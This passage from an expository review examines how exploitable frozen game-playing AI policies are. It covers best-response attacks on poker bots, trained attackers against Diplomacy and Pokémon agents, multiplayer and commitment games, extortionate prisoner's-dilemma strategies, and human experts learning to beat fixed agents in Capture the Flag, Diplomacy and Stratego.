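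Exploitability has to be calculated in the real game. Before Cepheus, developers solved simplified versions in which the program treated similar hands as identical. When Johanson and colleagues followed two of these programs through training, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose.

### What a lower bound can prove

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. According to Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, the version that programs play in competitions has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. No computer can visit them all even once, and the shortcuts that worked for limit hold'em are nowhere near enough to overcome this.

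Researchers can build a particular opponent and measure how much it wins. Exploitability is the most that any opponent can win, so if this one wins *g* per game, the exploitability is at least *g*. If it wins nothing, the policy's exploitability remains unknown, because a better opponent may exist.

Lisý and Bowling built an opponent called local best response. It keeps a probability for each hand the frozen program could hold and updates these after every action. It chooses its own action by looking one step ahead and assuming that nobody will bet again after that. This is a crude way to play poker, but it won several big blinds per hand from the best competition programs they tested. The top three programs of 2016 had finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand of one another. Folding every hand loses only 750 mbb per hand, so by this measure each tested program would have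 lost less by always folding than by playing its strategy.

A program that always matches the bet, whatever its cards, shows how loose such a bound can be. With 200 big blinds at stake, the best response waits until all the shared cards are out and bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It does so on half of its hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, for an average of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. When Lisý and Bowling allowed their opponent only to fold or match against this same program, it won 0. With two bet sizes added, it won 34, because it bet too early. When they made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49.

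Training an opponent by trial and error requires no poker-specific rules, but the trained opponent can still miss weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues compared theirs with local best response in a simplified form of hold'em. Against a program that acts at random, the trained opponent found 99% of the true exploitability and local best response found 65%. Against a program that always matches the bet, the trained opponent found 69% and local best response found 99%. Since either method can miss about a third of the exploitability, developers can get a tighter bound by trying several kinds of attacker and keeping the highest result.

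The same logic applies to the trained attackers that have beaten strong Go programs and to the one that Gray and colleagues trained against their Diplomacy agent. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it has none. Developers sometimes avoid this problem by measuring their methods' error exactly in smaller games, as *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) does for techniques behind the no-limit poker program Libratus.

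### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Many recent agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which means they improve by trial and error, usually in self-play. Until recently, researchers could calculate the exact exploitability of these agents only in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with 936 information states. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that calculates it in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games with 6 to 27 million information states each. One is a form of Liar's Dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

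They then trained agents in these games 7,000 times, using seven algorithms. Well-tuned general-purpose methods matched or beat methods designed specifically to approach an equilibrium. The result bears on Brown and Sandholm's suggestion that some famous agents lost to experienced humans because their training methods didn't guarantee reaching an equilibrium. A method without that guarantee can still produce a policy with low exploitability, at least in these five games, but its developers have to measure the policy's exploitability to know whether it did.

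Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new training method on three games of this kind and found that it lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives. They also trained an agent for no-limit hold'em. Its exact exploitability isn't available, so they played it against the program Slumbot, and it won 33 ± 19 mbb per hand over a million hands. This is good evidence that the agent beats Slumbot, but it shows almost nothing about how much the agent could lose to the strongest possible opponent. An earlier version of Slumbot was among the programs that lost several big blinds per hand to local best response.

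When researchers train an attacker against frozen agents, it often wins. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a comparison of several self-play methods in which an attacker trained against each frozen policy until the attacker stopped improving. It eventually won more than half of its games against every policy, and against one common method it won 96% from one side and 91% from the other. In *PokaiTrainer* (2026), one version of an agent for competitive Pokémon battles did reasonably well against fixed opponents, but an attacker that could see the agent's calculations exploited it in every mode of play.

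A weak attacker can make a policy look safer than it is. A best response always earns at least the value of the game, so an attacker that earns less has not found a best response, and its result depends on its own training as much as on the policy.

If an agent also searches during play, people face the combined policy of its network and its search. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) applied search at every decision in small games and measured the combined policy. With the strongest starting policies, one established search method seemed to raise exploitability slightly, even with extra computing time. That method is safe only if it runs until it converges, but here it stopped early, and small errors at one decision carried over into the next. Measuring the network alone therefore doesn't show how exploitable it will be when released with search.

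## Why the guarantee fails with more players or mixed motives

The guarantees for exact and approximate equilibrium policies both assume that the game has two sides with exactly opposed interests. With a third player, a frozen policy that is part of an exact equilibrium can lose repeatedly to people who have merely adjusted to it. With two players whose interests partly agree, the equilibrium policy may not be the best one to freeze.

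### The odd one out

Ann, Ben and Carl each pick heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the other two. The payoffs always add up to zero, and the rules give no player an advantage.

Suppose all three toss fair coins. In a quarter of games everyone matches and Ann gets 0. In another quarter she is the odd one out and gets −2, and in the remaining half she gets 1, so she averages 0. She would also average 0 if she always picked heads or always picked tails while Ben and Carl kept tossing coins. The same goes for Ben and Carl, so all three tossing fair coins is a Nash equilibrium in which each player averages 0.

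Now freeze Ann's policy and let Ben and Carl change theirs. When Ben and Carl pick the same side, Ann matches them half the time and pays out 2 the other half, so she averages −1. When they pick different sides, she is always in the majority and gets 1. If Ben picks heads with probability *b* and Carl with probability *c*, her average is

−4 × (*b* − ½) × (*c* − ½).

This is zero as long as either Ben or Carl keeps tossing a fair coin, whatever the other does. Once both settle on heads, it is −1, and Ben and Carl get half a point each.

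Ben and Carl don't have to agree on this beforehand. If Carl picks heads with probability *c*, Ben averages *c* − ½ against Ann's coin by picking heads and ½ − *c* by picking tails. He therefore does better on whichever side Carl favours, and the same is true for Carl. If Carl happens to pick heads 55% of the time, Ben does best by always picking heads, and once he does, always picking heads is best for Carl too. Each can learn this from his own results alone. Once both are on heads, either would drop from +½ to −½ by switching to tails. Only Ann would gain by changing, since she would get 0 by picking heads too, but her policy is frozen.

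No other frozen policy would have been safer. If Ann picks heads with probability *a*, she averages −2(1 − *a*) when the others both pick heads and −2*a* when they both pick tails. Her worst case is best at *a* = ½, where she averages −1 either way. Always picking heads is also part of an equilibrium worth 0, in which everybody picks heads, but it loses 2 per game if the others settle on tails.

Every finite game has a floor of this kind, which is the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. In a two-player zero-sum game, the floor equals the equilibrium payoff, by the minimax theorem. In this game, however, the equilibrium payoff is 0 and the floor is −1, so the other players could gain by learning.

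In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyse the same game at half the stakes and trace it to von Neumann and Morgenstern. They ask when a player in a symmetric game can secure an equal share of the total, which here is 0. Her opponents must all use the same strategy and change it only to a limited degree, and she must also model what they are doing. Without these conditions on the opponents, no strategy secures an equal share in some games, so letting the agent adapt doesn't fully solve the problem either.

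Ge and colleagues prove that their conditions fit gaming platforms with many players. If an agent's opponents are drawn at random from a large pool, each in effect plays the pool's average strategy, and one agent's games barely shift that average. But a frozen agent still does not model its opponents. If the pool drifts to 60% heads, Ann, who flips a fair coin, loses 0.04 a game on average, while an agent that noticed the drift could pick heads and win on average.

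### Equilibria that do not fit together

Players can also do badly when each computes a correct equilibrium. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes three vendors who each choose one of twelve spots around a circular beach every night, without seeing the others' choices. Customers go to the nearest stand. If all three vendors are on different spots, each earns $1 for every step to each of her two neighbours. The total is always $24, so an equal share is $8.

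Three vendors standing at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock are in equilibrium, because each earns $8 and none can earn more by moving alone. The same is true at 1, 5 and 9, and at 11, 3 and 7. Suppose each vendor computes a different one of these equilibria, and they turn up at 12, 1 and 11. The vendor at 12 earns $2, and the other two earn $11 each. Brown and Sandholm point out that this can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

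A vendor who picks her spot at random every night averages at least $6, whatever the others do. The other two can keep her average at $6 by standing opposite each other, since she then earns $6 wherever she goes. They average $9 each, and neither could earn more by moving alone. So, as in the odd-one-out game, two separate learners, each seeking only to maximize their own earnings, can arrive at the arrangement that is worst for the frozen player.

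A vendor who never moves is easier to hurt, because the others can stand on either side of her and leave her with $2. Yet in a trial tournament before the first official competition, a program that always chose the same spot beat a variety of sophisticated ones, probably because a vendor who stays put makes it easy for someone else to stand opposite, and the two then share $18. In the official competitions, programs mostly looked for a partner rather than squeezing a predictable vendor. Some pair stood opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in 2009 and 96.7% in 2010, compared with about 23% for random play. Somebody earned less than $6 in only 14.8% of rounds in 2009 and 1.6% in 2010, compared with 41.7% for random play.

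Computing even one equilibrium is harder with more players. According to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), exact methods do not scale to large multiplayer games, and the methods that do scale are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm explain part of the difficulty by showing that any two-player game in which interests partly agree can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game. They add a dummy player who makes no choices and whose payoff brings the total to zero. Three-player zero-sum games must therefore be at least as hard to solve as two-player games of mixed motives, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

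In multiplayer games, researchers use "exploitability" to mean how far a whole set of strategies is from equilibrium. It is zero when three players each flip a fair coin, although Ann can lose 1 a game if her opponents change their strategies. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) proposes a measure better suited to a policy that stays fixed after training. The policy's "vulnerability" is the difference, 1 in Ann's case, between its payoff against the strategies it trained with and its payoff against the worst strategies that new opponents might use.

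A policy can be vulnerable even when a safe one exists. In a game that MacQueen and Wright call Offense-Defense, one player either relaxes or defends, while two others each attack either her or each other. A successful attacker takes a fixed amount from the player attacked. Attacking her while she defends achieves nothing, and if the two attackers attack each other, their gains and losses cancel out. If she relaxes while they attack each other, everyone gets 0, and this is an equilibrium. An attacker who switches to attacking her takes the fixed amount from her but loses the same amount to the other attacker. But if both attack her, she loses twice the fixed amount. She could have frozen "defend" and never lost anything, but the definition of an equilibrium gives no reason to choose it over "relax".

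This game is a sum of two-player contests, each of which is zero-sum. But the equilibrium of the whole game is not an equilibrium in each contest, since either attacker would turn on the relaxed player if the other attacker weren't there. MacQueen and Wright prove that when a game is close to being such a sum, and its overall equilibria are also close to equilibria in every pair, a broad class of self-play methods produces policies with limited vulnerability. In their experiments on the toy game Leduc poker, self-play settled on strategies in a region where these conditions roughly held. That may be why self-play has done well in multiplayer poker, though the real game is much more complex than Leduc. Self-play has done less well in Diplomacy, where an agent called DORA played well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like agents.

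### Pluribus at a six-player table

Pluribus is the best-known test of a fixed strategy in a large game with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm trained it by self-play for six-player no-limit hold'em, using a method that isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in that game. They argued that an equilibrium might not be worth having with six players anyway, and aimed instead to consistently beat elite human players.

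In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each professional kept the same alias throughout so that the others could track their play, and the experimenters did not try to disguise Pluribus. The professionals divided $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb/game, with a standard error of 25.

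That standard error had already been reduced by AIVAT, a method that corrects for luck by estimating how much of each result came from the cards and from Pluribus's own random choices, and subtracting it. AIVAT typically cuts the variance about ninefold, so without it the standard error would have been around 75.

In the second experiment, two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about who their opponents were and could not deliberately team up. They won an average of 32 mbb/game (standard error 15). Elias lost 40 mbb/game (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20).

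An equilibrium would provide a guarantee in only one of these two experiments. If six copies of Pluribus were in equilibrium, a human who replaced one of them and faced the other five could not gain by any strategy. In the first experiment, all five of Pluribus's opponents could change how they played, as Ben and Carl could, so even an exact equilibrium would have guaranteed nothing. Pluribus won there too, which is good evidence that six-player poker is less dangerous for a frozen policy than the odd-one-out game, at least over 10,000 hands against people forbidden to collude.

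The results are much weaker evidence about whether the professionals were learning. A 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game, and for the second from about 3 to 61. Detecting learning would require comparing early hands with late ones. If the spread of results stayed constant, each half of the first experiment would have a standard error of about 35, and the difference between the halves would have one of about 50. Pluribus's win rate could have fallen by 80 mbb/game from the first half to the second, and a one-sided 95% test would still have missed it about half the time. That drop is larger than the margin professionals commonly aim to win from weaker players. The supplement to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) treats every hand as a draw from the same distribution, but acknowledges that this may not be exactly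 right because people may adjust their strategy.

The professionals had limited opportunities to learn, too. Each played about 3,850 hands on average, most of which barely involved Pluribus. They agreed not to use software to plan their play during a session, and they learned their luck-adjusted results only after the experiment ended. Their pay depended on how they did against the whole table, so they had as much reason to look for a weak human opponent as for a flaw in Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm withheld the program's code because people play poker for money, so outsiders also couldn't train an attacker against a copy. Like Polaris, Pluribus could beat professionals and still be open to enormous losses against a best response.

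### A frozen policy as a commitment

When two players' interests partly agree, being predictable can be an advantage. In the game below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column picks left | Column picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Row picks bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The row player gets 1 more from top than from bottom, whatever the column player does. If both choose at the same time, she therefore picks top, he picks left, and she gets 2. This is the only equilibrium. But if she commits to bottom and he knows it, his best reply is right, and she gets 3.

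She can do better still by committing to a mixture. If she picks top with probability *p*, the column player earns *p* from left and 1 − *p* from right, so he prefers right when *p* is below ½, and she averages 3 + *p*. At exactly ½ he is indifferent, and she gets 3.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour. With *p* = 0.49 instead, he prefers right and she gets 3.49 without relying on a tie-break.

Freezing a policy makes this commitment believable. A row player who could still adjust would be tempted to switch to top as soon as the column player had settled on right, because top would then earn her 4. He would anticipate the switch, or discover it after she made it, and go back to left.

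He still has to learn what the frozen policy is, and the most profitable commitment is the hardest to learn. With *p* at 0.49, right beats left by only 0.02 a game. By the sample-size formula for confirming an edge, he would need about 6,800 games to be 95% confident that right is better. While he stays on left, she averages 1.49, less than she would get at equilibrium. With *p* at 0.4, he needs only about 65 games, and she averages 3.4 once he switches to right. A developer who expects human opponents would do well to choose 0.4 and accept 3.4 a game instead of 3.49.

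Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that in any finite two-player game, a player who can commit first to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. She also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player. The main reason for the Nash result is that she can always commit to her equilibrium strategy, and she may do better with another.

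The theorem covers only the best commitment, and developers may well freeze a different one. Brown and Sandholm note that counterfactual regret minimization, the self-play method behind the strongest poker programs, eliminates any action that is always worse than another. In this game it would eliminate bottom and leave the row player with an equilibrium policy worth 2. The theorem also assumes that the opponent knows the commitment and plays the best reply to it. It does not carry over to larger groups. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

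Two players can fail even when they want the same thing. In MacQueen and Wright's example, both players get 1 if they choose the same letter, *a* or *b*, and 0 otherwise. One agent may learn *a* in self-play while another learns *b*. If both are then frozen and play each other, they get 0 in every game because neither can adapt. A person playing repeatedly with either agent would soon learn to match it.

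### Patrols that attackers can watch

Security services have used commitment strategies outside games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes ARMOR, which places road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS, which assigns US air marshals to flights. Both systems choose patrols at random with probabilities calculated in advance, assuming that attackers will watch the patrols and respond. The two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, because both can be better off if an attacker switches from a sensitive, well-guarded target to an unguarded one of little value.

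Some attackers don't bother to watch the patrols, or can't, for example when the officers are undercover. A security service would then seem to face a choice between the commitment strategy and the equilibrium strategy for a game in which both sides act at once. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many cases this choice is unnecessary. If any patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them, every optimal commitment strategy is also an equilibrium strategy. The airport meets this condition because each patrol covers a single target.

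Air marshals have to fly complete round trips, so their schedules don't meet that condition. Korzhyk and colleagues show what can go wrong, using an example in which a single patrol guards either sites 1 and 2 or sites 3 and 4. The attacker never has a reason to attack sites 3 or 4. The payoffs for an attack on site 1 or 2 are as follows.

| | Defender, if guarded or unguarded | Attacker, if guarded or unguarded |
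|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 10 or 9 | 2 or 5 |
| Site 2 | −2 or −3 | 3 or 4 |

In equilibrium the patrol always guards sites 1 and 2, the attacker chooses site 2, and the defender gets −2. If the patrol commits to guarding them half the time, an attacker who has watched it averages 3.5 at either site. If it guards them slightly less than that, he prefers site 1, and the defender gets about 9.5, which is 11.5 more than in equilibrium. If the attacker hasn't watched and goes to site 2 anyway, the defender gets −2.5 from the half-time patrol, half a point less than in equilibrium.

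In their simulated games with a single attack, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the two kinds of strategy hardly ever conflicted, even without the condition on schedules. They conflicted in a relatively large number of games when the attacker could strike several targets at once. The calculations also require the defender to know what the attacker wants, but in practice she generally doesn't know exactly.

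### A fixed strategy that profits from its partner's learning

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found fixed strategies for the repeated game that enforce a set relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. They called these zero-determinant strategies because a determinant equals zero in their proof.

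One of their examples needs only four probabilities. The table gives the program's chance of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round.

| Previous round | Chance it cooperates next | Change from what it just did | (Program's payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Only the program cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
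| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the expected change in the program's cooperation from one round to the next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long match, the average of this column must approach zero because the program's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Each number in the last column is 26 times the number in the third, so the last column's average must approach zero too. The program's average score therefore exceeds 1 by three times as much as its partner's does.

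This argument holds however the partner chooses his moves, even if he has a long memory or a clever rule. To raise his own score, he has to raise the program's by three times as much. The best he can do is cooperate every time, which gives him about 1.91 a round and the program about 3.73. Press and Dyson remark that a player whose partner simply adapts to improve his own score can set her strategy and "go to lunch". In their numerical experiments with a similar strategy, partners who improved their scores in small steps always ended up cooperating fully.

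A frozen strategy of this kind does badly against a copy of itself. It never cooperates after both sides have defected, so two copies eventually get stuck in mutual defection, getting 1 each per round. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that such strategies don't last in an evolving population, even if they could recognise one another, because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition.

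People may also refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs, without telling them that the opponent was a computer. Two of the programs were extortionate, the harsher one with the same factor of three. The other two were generous, meaning that they tied the scores together so that on average they never finished ahead of a partner. The extortionate programs beat their human partners, as the theory predicts, but earned only €0.192 and €0.208 a round, while the generous ones earned €0.235 and €0.237. The students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. During the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated, although this cost them money.

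Hilbe and colleagues attribute this mainly to concern for fairness, since more than half of the students reported that equality affected their decisions. Sixty rounds may also have been too few for some students to work out what paid best, though that wouldn't explain why they learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated.

A later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, used longer matches and told people that they were playing a computer. Once people had time to learn, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Press and Dyson had given a reason to expect this. They argued that refusing to cooperate makes sense only if it might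 persuade the other player to change, and someone who knows that the other player's strategy is fixed has no hope of doing that.

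## How people learn to beat an opponent that does not change

People who know that an opponent's strategy is fixed can study it instead of trying to influence it. Once every other player's policy is frozen, the game becomes a single-player problem, in which the learner can repeat an experiment as often as she likes and keep using what she learns.

### A game with one player left

*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a Markov decision process by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward at each step, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. A Markov game has the same parts, but several players act and their actions jointly determine what happens next.

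Freezing the other players turns a Markov game into a Markov decision process. Let *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) be the probability that state *s* leads to state *s′* when the learner picks action *a* and the opponent picks *b*. If the frozen opponent picks *b* with probability *π*(*b* | *s*), the learner faces

*P*<sub>*π*</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = sum over *b* of *π*(*b* | *s*) × *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*).

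The left-hand side no longer contains the opponent's action, only fixed odds. With six frozen opponents, *b* is a list of six actions and the sum runs over all such lists. If any of the six is still learning, the odds on the left keep changing and the reduction fails.

In games such as poker, the learner can't see the opponent's cards, so her "state" has to include everything she has seen so far in the current game. Given that history, the chance that the opponent holds a particular hand depends on the frozen policy, so it is fixed too.

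Suppose a runner has to carry a flag past a frozen guard through either the left or the right corridor, and gets through whenever the guard is in the other one. The guard chooses the left corridor in 70% of games, so going right succeeds 70% of the time, however often the runner does it. If the guard also goes towards a noise 90% of the time, a runner who throws a stone into the left corridor and then goes right gets through 90% of the time. A human guard would soon learn to ignore the stones, but the frozen guard still follows the noise 90% of the time, so the runner can keep using stones to influence which corridor it chooses.

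Because the odds never change, results from old games don't go out of date, and the runner can add them up over weeks. She can change one thing at a time and see what difference it makes. She doesn't need to hide her experiments from the guard, or vary her play once she has found the best plan.

### From a first win to a repeatable exploit

A player usually finds and learns to use an exploit in several steps. She starts by trying things that a good opponent would punish. When she notices a pattern in how the agent responds, she changes one thing at a time until she knows what causes it. She then practises until she can set up the right situation and act on it in time, and repeats the plan in new games.

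Players need to isolate the cause of a win because their first explanation may be wrong. If the runner throws a stone to the left, goes right and gets through, the stone may have worked, or the guard may have already been on the left, as he is in 70% of games. She can find out by throwing stones to the right and going left. The left corridor works 30% of the time without a stone and 90% of the time with one.

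Repeating what worked in one game helps a player tell whether the win was luck. Suppose she normally wins 20% of her games against an agent. When she wins, whatever she did differently in that game will look like the reason. If she does it again in the next three games and it makes no difference, her chance of winning all three is 0.8%. If it raises her chance of winning each game to 80%, she will win all three about half the time.

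General skill is harder to rule out, because people who play against an agent for weeks also get better at the game. One test is to try the same strategy against other opponents. Always throwing paper, for example, wins more often than it loses against the 36/32/32 player, but not against the equal-thirds player. A player whose results improve equally against everyone has got better at the game, but hasn't necessarily learned anything about the agent.

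### Capture the Flag with one map and with many

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues let people go through these steps against agents built at DeepMind. The agents play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Each team tries to take the other's flag and carry it home, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. During training, a program generated a new map for each game.

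Jaderberg and colleagues ran a tournament in which 40 people with experience of first-person video games played with and against game-playing agents. Teams of two humans averaged 16 fewer captures per game than teams of two agents, and people beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate. But the players couldn't talk to each other, didn't know which of the others were agents, and played only seven tournament games each.

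Two professional games testers had much better conditions for learning. They could talk freely, and they played repeatedly against the same fixed pair of agents on a single, particularly complex map that the agents had never trained on. They played exploratory games to learn the agents' preferred routes, drew maps of those routes, and then coordinated their captures to avoid them. After six hours they could win consistently.

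Jaderberg and colleagues then gave the testers a new map in every game. The testers found no strategy that won consistently, and even after twelve hours of practice they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

These percentages match 4 wins and 1 draw in 16 games. If that was the sample, the testers' true win rate could have been from about 7% to 52%. "Consistently" is also vague. Still, the testers did worse despite having more practice, so the change of maps is the most likely cause.

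The testers learned about both the agents and the map, and the two tests don't fully separate the effects. Knowing a map helps against any opponent, and the agents had to explore it again in every game. If the testers had also played a different pair of agents on the same map, the results would have shown how much of their success depended on knowing the first pair. Their winning strategy relied on avoiding particular routes, which suggests that the agents' habits mattered a good deal.

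Let *w*(*e*, *m*) be the chance that plan *e* beats the agents on map *m*. With one fixed map, the testers could look for the plan that worked best there. With a new map in each game, they needed a single plan that did well on average, and

max over *e* of the average over *m* of *w*(*e*, *m*) ≤ average over *m* of the max over *e* of *w*(*e*, *m*).

The right-hand side is how often they could win with a plan tailored to each map. To win that often, they would have had to work out the agents' routes early in each five-minute game. The agents' policy was frozen in both tests, but a habit such as "they come through the north corridor" depends on both the policy and the map. An exploit is repeatable only if the policy and the relevant part of its setting stay the same.

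Some patterns in the agents' play carry over from map to map. Only 0.5% of the agents' successful tags came from more than five map units away, compared with 17% of the humans', so keeping a distance from the agents should help on almost any map. At short range, people may know what to do and still be too slow, because the agents took an average of 258 milliseconds to respond to an opponent who had just come into view, while humans took 559.

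### One expert against six copies

Diplomacy always uses the same map, but a player can start as any of seven countries. Gray and colleagues studied the no-press version, in which players can communicate only through their moves. They tested three bots by having one human expert at a time play against six copies of the same bot. Since all six opponents followed fixed policies, the expert faced the one-person problem described above.

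An outright winner scores 100%. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centres (the territories that count towards winning) divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players would average one-seventh, or 14.3%.

DipNet, the weakest of the three bots, had learned to imitate human players. The second, the blueprint, was an improved imitator, and SearchBot added search to the blueprint. The table shows the average scores of the experts and of the attackers that Gray and colleagues trained.

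| Bot | Human experts | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | – |
| Blueprint | 22.5% | at least 54% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | at least 42% (against an imitation) |

SearchBot was too slow to train an attacker against, so the attacker trained against SearchBot-clone, a network that imitates SearchBot's moves without searching. Gray and colleagues think SearchBot is almost certainly much harder to exploit than the clone, so the 42% does not apply to SearchBot.

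For each country, the experts played five games against DipNet, then five against the blueprint, then five against SearchBot. Practice and familiarity with any habits the bots shared should have helped them most against SearchBot, yet they scored lowest against it. This strengthens the evidence that SearchBot was harder to beat, unless the experts were getting tired or losing interest.

Thirty-five games per bot is a small sample. If we roughly model each game as either a full win or a loss, with an average player winning one in seven, that player would win 2 or fewer of 35 games about 11% of the time, and 8 or more about 12% of the time. The experts' scores were equivalent to 2 wins against SearchBot and just under 8 against the blueprint, so neither result is clearly different from average. Their score against DipNet was equivalent to almost 14 wins, which is far too many to attribute to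 luck.

Gray and colleagues have too little data to conclude, as they do, that an expert human cannot exploit SearchBot even in repeated play. The experts averaged 40% as France and 0% as each of the other six countries, for an overall score of 5.7%. The France score could be two lucky wins in five games or the beginning of an exploit. Another twenty games as France would have been the obvious next step.

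People can miss serious weaknesses in a fixed policy over 35 games. The experts scored 22.5% against the blueprint, while the attacker scored at least 54% against it. However, the attacker had the advantage of starting from a copy of the blueprint's network and practising for as long as the experimenters allowed.

Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which illustrates the difference between exploiting an opponent and playing well in general. BRBot knows the blueprint's policy and picks the move that would earn the most if all the other players followed that policy. Against six copies of the blueprint, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot 52.7%. But one BRBot among six SearchBots scored only 11.1%, while one SearchBot among six BRBots scored 17.2%.

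### Whether experts improve over a series

The clearest report of people learning to beat a frozen agent comes from Pokémon. For *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for the official tournament format, in which each player commands two creatures at a time and both players choose their moves simultaneously. Their best agent, which trained and played with a single team, won all five matches against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won matches against an expert who had qualified for the World Championships. According to feedback reported in the paper, the agent was very strong at first, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. The paper doesn't count early and late wins, so it doesn't show how quickly the players adapted.

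They also trained attackers against four of their agents. After three million training steps, the attackers won about 100% of games against each agent. So the agents certainly had exploitable weaknesses, though the human players may have found different ones.

Using a single team keeps the setting constant, much like using a single map. An agent that can play many teams gives opponents less repetition to learn from, but it can be weaker with a given team than an agent trained only on that team. A single-team agent won 92 of 100 games against an agent trained on thirty teams when both used the team they knew. With unfamiliar teams, the thirty-team agent won 67 of 100.

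Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, designed a match to give a human expert time to learn. Their program, Ataraxos, plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. He could prepare between games and knew that the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought the program had a large handicap because only Niemeijer could adapt.

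An opponent who doesn't know that an agent is frozen has less reason to look for exploits. Sokota and colleagues make this point about DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, which won 42 of 50 counted games on a website in 2022. Its opponents didn't know that they were playing a bot or that its strategy was fixed, so they couldn't know that it was safe to repeat a trick. At the 2023 World Championship, people did know, and DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. But the championship players were also much stronger, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of knowing.

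Niemeijer also played 100 games of Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The first 50 were against a version of the program that chose moves without search, and the other 50 against a version with search.

Two other recent programs have played series against leading humans. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, tested Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. It played the top-ranked human ten times on each of two consecutive days, so he had a night to analyse the first ten games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, studied Generals.io, an online war game in which players have half a second per move and every game has a new map. They entered the same version of their agent on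 the public ranking ladder for two months, and it played a few more games over the following three months. The two highest-rated humans, Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, played it repeatedly.

| Game | Human opponent | Games | Agent's wins–losses–draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Niemeijer | 20 | 15–1–4 |
| Barrage, without search | Niemeijer | 50 | 26–21–3 |
| Barrage, with search | Niemeijer | 50 | 31–14–5 |
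| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 20 | 16–4–0 |
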